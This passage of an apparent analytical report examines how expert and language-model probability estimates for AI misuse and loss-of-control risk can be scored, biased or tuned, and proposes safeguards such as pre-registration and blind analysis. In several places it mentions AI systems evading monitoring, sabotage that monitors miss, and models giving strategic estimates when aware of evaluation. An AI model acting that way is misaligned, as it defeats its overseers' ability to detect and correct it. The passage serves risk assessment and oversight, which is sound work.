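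Cooke also said that gaming the system was "theoretically possible and would be easy to spot", and that in all the applications he and his colleagues had suspected only one expert of letting business interests influence his answers. An answer of 1% beside four answers of 10% is easy to spot, but an honest dissenter with better information could give the same answer, and an answer of 6% would hardly stand out. Many of the panels also dealt with subjects such as volcanoes and ice sheets, where experts probably had less money at stake than an AI company's staff would.

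The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence. In it, 169 subject specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) made short-run and long-run forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have now resolved, and accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the long-run risks. This suggests that weighting people by short-run accuracy would have done little to settle whether the high or the low estimates deserved more trust, though it doesn't show that anyone shaded a forecast.

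Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found a pattern closer to the example. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is further away. If so, an expert could shade only the targets without being dishonest, and here the shading would have made the risk look larger.

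Someone with no motive to distort their forecasts would also give ordinary ones for the near future and alarming ones for 2100 if they expected AI progress to accelerate. The superforecasters, who were less worried, did not prove more reliable about AI. On four measures of AI progress, they had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

Scoring probably works best against a bias that the expert hasn't noticed and that affects answers to seed and target questions alike. It is least effective against an expert who knows which questions matter to his employer.

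### Rare events

Even if every target question eventually had an answer, scoring would do little to discourage people from understating rare events. Under the quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule, an expert who reports a probability q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. For someone who believes the probability is p, the expected cost of reporting q instead is

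(p − q)²

An expert who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.1% therefore raises his expected penalty by 0.009², or about 0.00008, on a scale where the worst penalty is 1. If the organiser deducted $10,000 times the penalty from the expert's fee, the misreport would cost him 81 cents on average.

The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at −ln of the probability that the expert gave to what actually happened. The expected cost of misreporting is then

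p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is about 0.014 in the same case. The two rules use different scales, so it helps to compare each cost with that of a more ordinary misreport, saying 40% when one believes 50%:

| Belief | Report | Expected cost, quadratic rule | Expected cost, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

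Under the quadratic rule, the penalty for the tenfold understatement is less than a hundredth of the penalty for saying 40%. Under the logarithmic rule, it is about 70% as large, so the logarithmic rule is clearly better for rare events. The quadratic rule penalises a tenfold overstatement 100 times as much as a tenfold understatement, and the logarithmic rule penalises it five times as much. Scoring therefore does more to deter an advocate from inflating a small risk than to deter a company from understating it.

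Under the logarithmic rule, an expert who reports zero for an event that then happens faces an infinite penalty, so the organiser has to set a limit, and can't collect a very large penalty from someone paid a modest fee. The rule also penalises understating a risk only if the event happens. If an expert answers 100 independent questions about events that each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. In that case, someone who reported 0.1% every time beats an expert who honestly reported 1%, under either rule.

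Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recognise the problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They want scoring rules that reward fine distinctions between very small probabilities, and exercises in which people practise judging chances below 1%. The classical model is not an easy alternative. Hanea and Nane say that its version for yes-or-no events has had few applications and needs many more seed questions.

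### Questions that nobody can check

Several methods try to reward honesty when there is no known true answer, by comparing each person's report with other people's. One is peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) describes it as using a proper scoring rule to reward reports that help predict other people's reports.

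Suppose two experts separately look for a dangerous flaw in an AI system. The organiser knows that when one expert finds a flaw, the other does so 60% of the time, and that when one finds nothing, the other finds a flaw 20% of the time. The organiser therefore enters a forecast on the first expert's behalf that the second will report a flaw, using 60% if she reports one and 20% if she doesn't, and scores it under the quadratic rule. If she did find a flaw and the second expert is honest, her expected penalty is lower for reporting it (0.24) than for denying it (0.40).

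Now suppose both experts want the system to look safe. If the second always reports no flaw, the first gets a penalty of 0.36 for reporting a flaw and 0.04 for reporting none. Two experts who always report no flaw therefore get 0.04 each, much less than the average of about 0.19 for two honest experts. Two who always report a flaw get 0.16 each, which is also slightly less than the honest average.

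*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names two main obstacles to using peer prediction. Other patterns of behaviour can be as stable as truth-telling and pay as much or more, and the organiser has to know the probabilities in advance, such as the 60% and 20% above. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a laboratory test in which people told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer-prediction payments. The task took little effort and nobody had explained to the participants that honesty could pay, so a real organiser might do better. But this literature assumes that people care only about their payment, as *Buying Private Data without Verification* points out, and an expert with a motive also cares how the reports are used.

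Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum does not require the organiser to know the probabilities. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what share of the panel will choose each answer. The main part of the score for an answer is

ln(actual share choosing the answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the experts' predictions. If 30% of the panel say that uplift is large and the predicted share was 20%, each of them gets ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Those who hold a view expect it to be more common than the rest of the panel does, so each person expects to score best by reporting their true opinion.

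The full score also rewards accurate predictions of the other experts' answers, and an organiser can set it up so that the panel's scores add up to zero. If everyone then answers "small" and predicts that everyone else will too, each expert scores zero, which is also the average for an honest panel. Experts who share a motive therefore lose no points on average by all giving the answer they want. An expert who answered differently might score well, because his answer would be more common than anyone had predicted, but he would do this only if he cared more about the score than the result. The method also can't correct a panel that has sincerely persuaded itself of a low figure, because it rewards people for reporting what they believe.

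### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose a simpler method for forecasters with strong records. The organiser divides them into two separate teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report the truth, the best way to predict its median is to work out the truth.

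Karger and colleagues acknowledge that other outcomes are also stable. Suppose that three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues solve this by assuming that at least one forecaster always makes the effort and that the others know it. An organiser with a motive could leave that person off the panel.

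Even an honest forecaster may shift her forecast toward the other team's if she expects that team to be biased. In Karger and colleagues' model, people care about both the truth and the prize, and they report a weighted average of their best estimate and what they expect others to say. If a forecaster believes 10%, expects the other team's median to be 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she reports (10% + 3 × 2%) / 4, or 4%. A larger prize would move her report closer to 2%.

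Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding some fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. If a panel of nine is split into teams of four and five, there is a 59% chance that everyone on the larger team misses it. An employee on the smaller team who knew the results of a confidential safety test could therefore expect to score better by leaving them out of her forecast.

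In a randomised experiment, 1,284 participants forecast matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as Brier scoring. Both groups were more accurate than people who had no reward for accuracy, although the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group on a measure that covered their full forecast ranges. The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate effort, but little evidence that it restrains people with a motive, because few participants can have had a stake in the answers. The reciprocal group also had to predict the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, whom the organisers rewarded for being right about the real outcomes. A panel estimating loss of control would have no such check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point in *Recursive forecasting*, arguing that if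 an AI system's predictions are scored against its later predictions and never against reality, any answer will do as long as the predictions agree.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed that tournaments on existential risk pair each long-run question with one about the other team's median forecast, so that forecasters would get feedback within days instead of decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the people who best predicted others' views tended to give lower estimates of risk. Giving them more weight would have lowered the tournament's estimates. They may have been better forecasters in general, but people whose own views are near the middle may also find it easier to guess the median. Advocates of low and high estimates could each choose the explanation that suited them.

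### The analyst's choices

An analyst with a motive can influence the result through the choice of seed questions, without persuading any expert to shade an answer. In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, but specialists did better on the AI benchmarks. An analyst who used only the AI questions as seeds would probably give specialists more weight, which would raise the estimated risk from AI because specialists were more worried about it. An analyst who used all the resolved questions would not give specialists more weight. Both choices are defensible, since AI questions are closer to the target and a larger set gives more reliable scores.

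The settings of the scoring method matter too. Suppose two experts gave equally informative answers to 20 seeds and earned calibration scores of 0.57 and 0.046. On a target question, the better-calibrated expert says 1% and the other says 10%. The analyst can get any of these answers:

| Choice | Weight on the better-calibrated expert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at the conventional 0.05 | 100% | 1% |
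| No cut-off | 93% | 1.7% |
| No cut-off, calibration power halved | 75% | 3.2% |
| Equal weights | 50% | 5.5% |

Calibration power is a setting that calculates the experts' scores as if there were fewer seeds, which brings the scores closer together. Hanea and Nane advise using it only to compare studies with different numbers of seeds, so an analyst who used it to set weights would need a good explanation. Choosing whether to use a cut-off would attract less attention.

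By choosing the panel, the analyst can affect the result even through experts who end up with no weight. In the earlier of the two ice-sheet studies, two experts shared all the weight under item weighting. Hanea and Nane found that removing either of them made little difference to the combination's calibration score, but that removing a third expert, who had no weight, cut the score by more than half. His answers had helped set the ranges that the method uses to construct everyone's distributions.

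Cooke answered in the interview that anyone should be able to change an analyst's arbitrary choices in the software, including the cut-off and the calibration power, and see the effect. If the analyst publishes the answers and the settings, a critic can produce the table above in minutes, but can't easily find out which seed questions the analyst considered and never asked, or which experts the analyst never invited.

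### Limiting one expert's influence

An analyst can choose seed questions that give an expert the same motive to distort his answer as the target question does. If the analyst worries that a company's staff will understate what its model can do, one seed question could be how the model will score on an outside test next month. An expert who understates that score risks hurting his calibration score. If he answers honestly and understates only the long-run target, reviewers can ask him to reconcile the two answers. This works better against large distortions, because 20 seed questions can't reliably reveal a small, consistent bias.

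**Unmarked seeds.** Hanea and Nane describe questionnaires that mix seed and target questions in random order. Experts will recognise some seeds about past events, but may not recognise seeds about the near future. An expert who can't tell which questions count towards his score has a reason to answer all the short-run questions honestly. Mixing doesn't help with a question about loss of control by 2040, because any expert would know it is a target.

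In the example with five experts, capping any one expert's weight at 0.4 raises the combined estimate from 3.7% to 6.4%. But a cap also limits an honest expert who is much better than the others, and performance weighting seems to work mainly by finding one or two such people.

**Robust averages.** An unweighted median stays at 10% until three of the five experts shade their answers. A weighted median doesn't give this protection, because it equals the answer of any expert with more than half the weight. In the example, it would be 1%. Medians also discard honest warnings. If four experts say 1% and the fifth has found a serious flaw and says 50%, the average is 10.8% but the median is 1%. For catastrophic risks, losing that warning could be worse than letting one motivated expert move the average.

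**Results with each expert removed.** Without the fifth expert, the weighted answer in the example rises from 3.7% to 10%. Without any one of the others, it falls to about 3.2%. Publishing these figures lets readers see that the result depends on one person and examine that person's reasons. Readers learn much less from them when several experts lean the same way. If three of the five report 1% and all have equal weight, the average is 4.6%, and removing any one of the three raises it only to 5.5%.

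## Using these methods for AI misuse and loss of control

Scoring experts requires questions with known answers, and some AI risks have far more of these than others. Criminals attack computer systems every day, and several organisations count the results. Biological attacks are rare. A catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so nobody has a record of predicting one.

### What can be scored

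Cyber misuse has the most data, but the figures depend heavily on their source. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) translates AI companies' differing thresholds for misuse into a common unit, the extra harm expected per year. For cyber attacks, it starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024. The FBI counts only what victims report to it, while the larger figure includes spending on defence. A seed question therefore has to be about a named source's figure, such as the total the FBI published, because experts could dispute any answer about what cybercrime actually cost.

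When Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons, they found the evidence "too thin to support a quantitative floor". Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, because even if the chance of an attack were 11% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of going 25 years without one. The lack of recent attacks is also weak evidence about the risk when AI can help the attacker.

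Experts have no agreed list of steps to estimate for loss of control. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of cyberattack techniques has no equivalent for loss of control or biological weapons. Two panels could therefore estimate different events and call both loss of control.

Some seed questions are possible in all three domains, but they get further from the targets as the data run out:

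| Domain | Possible seed question | Related target | How near it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | What total will Chainalysis report for ransom payments in the next half-year? | Attempts, success rates and ransoms combined | Near, but AI's share stays unknown |
| Cyber | How many vulnerabilities will the US government add next quarter to its list of those under attack? | Chance of breaking in through unpatched software | Moderately near |
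| Cyber | In a planned trial, how many more steps of a practice attack will novices complete with AI than without it? | Uplift in the chance of success | Near for skill, far for the number of attackers |
| Biological | In a pending trial, how much better will people plan with AI than with only the internet? | Uplift in planning | Moderately near, since a plan is not a weapon |
| Biological | What share of disguised test orders will DNA suppliers refuse in the next audit? | Chance that screening stops an attacker | Near, for that one step |
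| Loss of control | What share of planted sabotage will a company's monitoring catch in the next outside test? | Chance that safeguards fail | Moderately near, since people planted the sabotage |
| Loss of control | In what share of test runs will the next model break an explicit limit? | Chance that a model acts against instructions when it matters | Far |
| Loss of control | None | Chance that people cannot regain control | No seed available |

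The cyber questions have a serious gap, because an expert could predict next quarter's ransom payments perfectly while believing that AI caused all of the increase or none of it. Jackson and colleagues report that the usual vulnerability trackers don't record AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. They also expect that once criminals use AI routinely, nobody will be able to observe what attackers achieve without it. Trials with recruited participants may then become the only way to measure uplift.

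Murray and colleagues make one prediction that connects AI's abilities with incident counts. One of their models implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. They also hope to register predictions before trials of AI's effect on attackers. Both would make good seed questions, but for the first it will be hard to say which level of ability caused a change, because AI systems keep improving while the attacks are being counted.

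Cyber misuse could easily supply 20 seed questions a quarter, but the calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, and these would not be. If the police shut down a large gang, most of that quarter's answers may be unusually low, and a well-calibrated expert could get a terrible score. Spreading the questions over a year and several data sources would help, but by then the AI systems in the target questions may be out of date.

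When seed questions are about pending evaluations, a company's staff may already know the result, or may be able to influence it through how hard they try to bring out what the model can do. If they score well for either reason, the score reflects their access rather than their judgment. It would be safer to take these seeds from tests that outsiders run, and to ask the questions before anyone at the company has seen results.

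### Misjudging AI's effect on one's own work

METR's 2025 trial with software developers shows why seed questions about uplift are worth the trouble. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked through 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside specialists in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

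The slowdown itself is out of date, since the trial used tools from early 2025 and AI has become far better at programming. But the programmers got the direction of the effect wrong even after doing the work. Beforehand, they had expected tasks to take 0.76 times as long with AI, and the true figure was 1.19, so their forecast was off by a factor of about 1.6. An error of that size in each parameter would compound quickly. Attackers differ from open-source programmers and could misjudge the effect in the opposite direction. Still, the result is a good reason to score experts on measured uplift instead of relying on their experience of using AI.

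### What human panels have produced

SaferAI's nine cybersecurity specialists used the IDEA protocol for the ransomware scenario, and superforecasters led the discussion. In each round, every specialist gave about 50 sets of estimates, covering ten parameters at five levels of AI capability. This took weeks or months of part-time work for a single scenario.

Murray and colleagues found that the specialists disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The panel was therefore least certain about the parameters that someone could inflate the most. The average modelled loss was also higher than three-quarters of the simulated results, so a few very high outcomes accounted for much of it.

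The team checked whether each specialist gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, rather than scoring the specialists on seed questions. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between specialists, with a mean of 0.38. As the team acknowledges, this is a weak substitute for calibration because the whole group could be wrong. It would also penalise a specialist who confidently and correctly disagreed with the others.

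The test with falsified values was meant to check the other human input, the outside review of the baseline. The reviewer caught all three altered probabilities out of twelve, so SaferAI concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. But the team published his comments on only the three altered steps, so we don't know how many of the nine genuine values he also disputed. If he had objected to six of the twelve values at random, he would have had a 9% chance of catching all three false ones, and with nine objections the chance would have been 38%.

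His warning that some values might be false makes the test easier still, since reviewers don't normally get one. A more informative version would use several reviewers, leave some of them unwarned, and report false alarms. It should also shift values both up and down, by about as much as motivated tuning probably would. This would work for baseline cyber figures, which reviewers can check against some evidence. For loss of control, the original value would also be a guess, so a reviewer who preferred the altered one might be right.

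In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger panel about the whole range of AI risks. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts estimated the probabilities of different levels of harm from 24 risks over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations carried on as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic safeguards, it remained above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

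The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the experts' average belief, not how accurate that belief is. Saeri and colleagues state that the figures are not calibrated frequencies. The category combines harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and accidents, so the 21.5% can't be used as an estimate of either misuse or loss of control alone.

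Experts could also interpret the threshold for catastrophe differently. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 4% increase would add $100 billion in losses over five years. An expert who counted losses this way could reasonably give a high probability, while another who was thinking of a million deaths gave a low one. Readers also cannot combine the 24 answers into an overall probability without knowing how much the risks overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they mostly described the same few events, it could be closer to 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk.

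One motivated expert on a panel of 272 has very little influence. Raising their answer from 10% to 100% would move the average by a third of a percentage point. A bias in who joined the panel would matter much more, and a large panel doesn't protect against it. Several people who build AI risk models helped write the study, and many of the people who wrote it also took part as experts. Agreement between the study and those models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A dozen short-run seed questions would have added little to each expert's workload and shown whether the most worried experts were better or worse calibrated than the rest.

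### Language models as estimators

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine scenarios, far more than its human panel could provide, so it had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five cybersecurity specialists. The simulated specialists gave only one round of estimates, because a second round had made little difference to their quality in early experiments. They sometimes gave a lower uplift for a more capable AI system, even though the prompt said that it could do everything the weaker one could. They also gave lower estimates of quantities than the human panel did, which lowered the total. For the ransomware scenario, the human panel's estimates produced an increase in risk that was in some cases more than ten times as large.

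Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. (Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber study.) They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's score, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other scores and descriptions of the systems. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about five or six percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. Two of the benchmarks came out after these models' training data ended, so the models can't have remembered those answers.

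These are a kind of seed question, and the models did well on them. But filling in a missing score among similar scores is much easier than estimating how many gangs would use a new AI system. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware elicitation, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged from them for counts. They also repeated a well-known elicitation on ice sheets. For 2050 with high warming, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise were about half the human panel's.

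The models' ranges were less reliable, containing the true benchmark score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. Doing so in a risk model would probably make the 95th percentile too low, even if the best guesses were good.

Performance weighting is an obvious remedy, and it is cheap to try because a language model can answer hundreds of seed questions in minutes. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's approach to panels of language models answering multiple-choice exam questions. They did not use the full classical model, which needs percentiles and a cut-off. They made each model's weight proportional to

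e^(average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer)

which is the geometric mean of those probabilities. If one model's geometric mean is 0.8 and another's is 0.4, the first gets two-thirds of the weight. This is much gentler than the classical model, which often gives one expert everything.

On the harder of two exams, weighting three strong models instead of averaging them equally raised their combined accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0%. For a mixed panel of seven models, weighting raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best single model scored 88.0%. So weighting helped mostly by limiting how much the weaker models lowered the panel's accuracy.

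One of Zheng and Zhang's experiments resembles the case of an expert who answers honestly except where he has a stake. They combined three real models with five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Averaging all eight equally got 67% of the economics questions right. Weighting them by their overall record raised this to 85%, and weighting them by their record in economics raised it to 89%.

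That is encouraging, but it worked because Zheng and Zhang had economics questions with known answers. No such questions exist to identify an expert who is wrong only about loss of control. Weighting by subject also needs many seed questions. With the seven-model panel, it did slightly worse than weighting by overall record when there were five seed questions per subject, and slightly better when there were fifty.

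### New choices for the analyst

Replacing people with language models removes the influence of experts' careers and employers, but gives the analyst more choices. The choice of model seems to matter most. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware test, changing the persona on the same model moved first-round estimates by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while changing the model behind the same persona moved them by 4.8. After the simulated discussion, the difference between personas had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Agreement among five personas is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five specialists. For the counts, Claude Opus 4.1's estimates of uplift were higher than the human panel's at high capability levels, whereas those of SaferAI's simulated specialists were often lower. The two comparisons had different set-ups, but an analyst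 who wanted a high or a low figure could find a published precedent for either.

The prompt offers finer control. In its prompt, SaferAI tells the model that it has historically been overconfident, and to remember that AI makes errors which take time to fix, making an attack more likely to fail. Another instruction works in the opposite direction, saying that a difference between the benchmark task and the attack step should increase uncertainty but not necessarily lower the estimate. Each instruction is defensible. Because SaferAI published the prompts, a critic can delete a sentence, run the estimates again and see how much it mattered.

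An analyst can do the same in private and keep the version with the best result. Human panels are too expensive to repeat until they give the desired answer, but a simulated panel might cost a few dollars. Even repeating a panel for a good reason can be selective. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that both simulated panels gave ransom estimates below the baseline. The information sheet listed a 30% chance of payment and an average of $550,000 from victims who pay, and most simulated specialists had started from the product of the two. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. They were right to fix the ambiguity, but they would have been much more likely to miss one that happened to bring the models closer to the humans. An analyst should choose the model, prompt and number of runs in advance, and publish every run, including those made before a correction.

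A company might also ask its own model to review its risk report, since the model can read thousands of pages overnight. But the company trained that model, and may have used documents that explain why the company considers its approach safe. SaferAI's study has a milder form of this circularity, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates and its own Cybench score helped define the state-of-the-art level of AI capability. Jackson and colleagues worry that models' estimates could become biased or even strategic as models become more aware of when people are evaluating them. This is a particular problem for loss of control, because a model that was hiding something could be helping to estimate how likely models are to do so.

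An analyst can run the counterfactual test on a language model because, unlike a person, it can rate each version of a report with no memory of the other. The analyst can replace the company's name with a competitor's, or move the threshold so that the same result fails. If the rating changes, the model is responding to something other than the evidence. The test would miss a bias that applied to every company equally, and a model might recognise a well-known report whatever name was on it. Using models from several developers would help with the first problem, unless they all learned the same assumptions from similar data.

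### Whether to put a number on loss of control

METR's review of the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report ended with the word "low" rather than a calculated probability. There is a good case for stopping there, because a calculated probability can depend mostly on guesses. Suppose a model of loss of control gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe if the company's tests are sound, but there is a 5% chance that the tests badly understate what the AI can do, in which case the risk is 10%. The total is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the 5% and 10% figures, which nobody can check. Changing them to 2% and 5% would cut the total to about 0.2%. Murray and colleagues expect the chance that tests miss capabilities to outweigh every other parameter once modellers include it explicitly.

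The other parameters would not be independent either. An AI system that can evade monitoring is probably also better at the other steps of an escape. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45, and that most current models assume independence. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may give something like a lower bound on risk because the models cover only some routes to harm, whereas a safety threshold calls for an upper bound. Several of the paper's authors build such models, so they might gain from a call for more research, but most of these problems count against their own work.

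A regulator could instead set the threshold on something measurable. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues make no estimate of harm and propose checking whether a new model breaks the existing trend in AI progress.

The counterargument is that someone still has to decide whether to release the system. A company that releases it is treating the risk as below some level, and if nobody states that level, nobody can dispute it. Refusing to calculate can also be motivated tuning. A company that expects a high figure has a reason to call the risk unquantifiable, and so does a campaigner who expects a low one. One test is whether they would still object to the calculation if they expected the opposite result.

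Rough numbers can also be useful when the estimate of total risk is not credible. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may disagree about the expected damage and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order. If every route to harm must get past a monitoring system, halving the share of sabotage the system misses halves the risk, whatever the other parameters are. An analyst does not need the probability of catastrophe to compare this improvement with a safeguard that cuts the risk by a tenth.

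A single probability of losing control seems too easy to tune and too hard to check to justify a release. A company should still give some numbers, though. It could publish the parts that outsiders can measure and work out the tipping value for the part they can't. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, an outside test finds that monitoring misses 5% of planted sabotage, and a panel thinks one missed attempt in ten would end in catastrophe. The tipping value for the chance that the AI makes a serious attempt during the year is then 0.0001 / (0.05 × 0.1), or 2%. Experts can debate whether the real chance is above or below 2% without claiming to know the exact figure. But an AI system that was trying to avoid notice might evade monitoring more often than the testers' planted sabotage did. If monitoring missed 20% of its attempts, the tipping value would be only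 0.5%.

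## Rules about who sets the numbers, and when

A company that publishes a tipping value can still choose the outside test, the panel and the threshold after learning which choices would help it. Some safeguards address this by fixing who makes each choice and when. These safeguards don't depend on the experts' honesty, so they can still help where scoring fails.

### Committing in advance

Under advance commitment, a team writes down its plan before anyone runs the model. The plan specifies the scenarios, the equation, the methods for obtaining each parameter and combining the experts' answers, the threshold, and the part of the result that will be compared with it, such as the 95th percentile. It also specifies what the company will do if the result is above the threshold and what it will do if the result is below. The team may depart from the plan, but it must publish the result from the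 original plan next to the new one and explain the change.

Medical researchers have tried this on a large scale. Since 2000, they have increasingly registered each trial and its main outcome publicly before the results are known. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration may not be the only cause of the drop, since ordinary care also improved and left less for new treatments to add.

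A commitment matters most for a parameter that has weak evidence and a large effect. Anterola and colleagues multiply their whole estimate of harm by a number that depends on how a company releases its system. The number is 1 if anyone can use the system through the company's servers, lower if the company restricts access, and possibly higher if anyone can download it. They consider the evidence for this number the weakest in their model. A company that chose 0.2 instead of 0.5 for a restricted release would cut the estimated harm by 60% without changing anything else.

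If a company worries that a detailed plan would reveal secrets, it could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string of characters calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered it. When the company later shows the plan to a reviewer, the reviewer can use the hash to check that it is the original. Someone outside the company has to count the hashes it publishes, because it could cheat by publishing hashes of ten plans and revealing only the most convenient one.

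### Blind analysis

Committing to a plan in advance does little if the people writing it can already guess the result. Physicists partly address this with blind analysis, hiding the result from themselves until they have finished all the work that could affect it.

In 2021 a team at the physics laboratory Fermilab published a measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The result depended on the frequency of a clock. Two physicists outside the team had shifted that frequency slightly and kept the true value secret. The team could carry out and check every step of the analysis, but its answer was wrong by an unknown amount, so nobody on the team could steer it towards the value that theory predicted. The team learned the true frequency only after its members had voted to accept the analysis.

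Risk modellers could ask an outsider to multiply every total by a secret factor between 0.1 and 10 before the modellers see it. They would still see which assumptions matter most, as with the relative scale in the SSHAC guidelines. In a model with only a few parameters, the organiser should also withhold some of them from the experts. An expert who estimates the chance that an attack succeeds usually doesn't need to know how many attacks the model assumes.

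Blinding also interferes with useful checks. For example, SaferAI's comparison with worldwide ransom payments requires the real total. An outsider could make the comparison and tell the team only that the total is wrong by more than a factor of three, not whether it is too high or too low. The team would then have to look for errors in both directions.

Blind analysis doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy used it and still reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, largely because of a badly connected cable. A team that finds such a mistake after seeing the answer should correct it and publish both the original and corrected results.

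### Estimating, setting the threshold and deciding

JPMorgan's traders gained from a lower risk figure, and their own office designed the model that produced it. A simple rule to prevent this is to give three jobs to different people. One group estimates the risk, another sets the threshold before seeing the estimate, and a third decides what to do. The third group may accept a risk above the threshold, but it may not change the estimate. If the estimate is $1.2 billion a year and the threshold is $1 billion, the group has to state in writing that it accepts the extra $200 million, and explain why. If it couldn't accept a risk above the threshold, anyone who sincerely thought a system's benefits justified the risk would have a reason to look for a lower estimate.

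Companies mostly set their own thresholds, and some have set none. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count that nine of twelve published safety policies had capability thresholds. They also found that Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for cyber attacks, and that a system could reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. They intend their own calculation to inform where thresholds are set, and state that it does not determine release decisions.

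Separation inside one company is weaker than it looks, since all three groups may own shares in the company. That is one argument for having a regulator compare the result with the threshold, as Touzet and colleagues suggest. They also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with requirements that apply whatever the estimate is, so nobody can avoid those requirements by biasing a parameter. But they think strong guarantees of this kind are hard to give for AI, because developers don't fully understand how their systems work.

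### Tipping values and bounds

A tipping value shows how wrong a parameter would have to be to change the decision. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year, each has a 0.002 chance of success, and each success does $500 million of damage. The expected damage is 200 × 0.002 × $500 million, or $200 million a year. If the threshold is $1 billion, the tipping value for the chance of success is

$1 billion / (200 × $500 million) = 0.01

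The analyst then compares the tipping value, 0.01, with the experts' range. If their 90% range runs from 0.0005 to 0.008, the tipping value lies outside it, and uncertainty about this parameter seems fairly unlikely to change the decision. If the range runs up to 0.03, the experts' evidence doesn't settle which side of the tipping value the parameter is on, whatever their best guess is. The experts should give their ranges before anyone tells them the tipping value.

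The tipping value also depends on the other parameters:

| Attempts per year | $250 million per success | $500 million per success | $1 billion per success |
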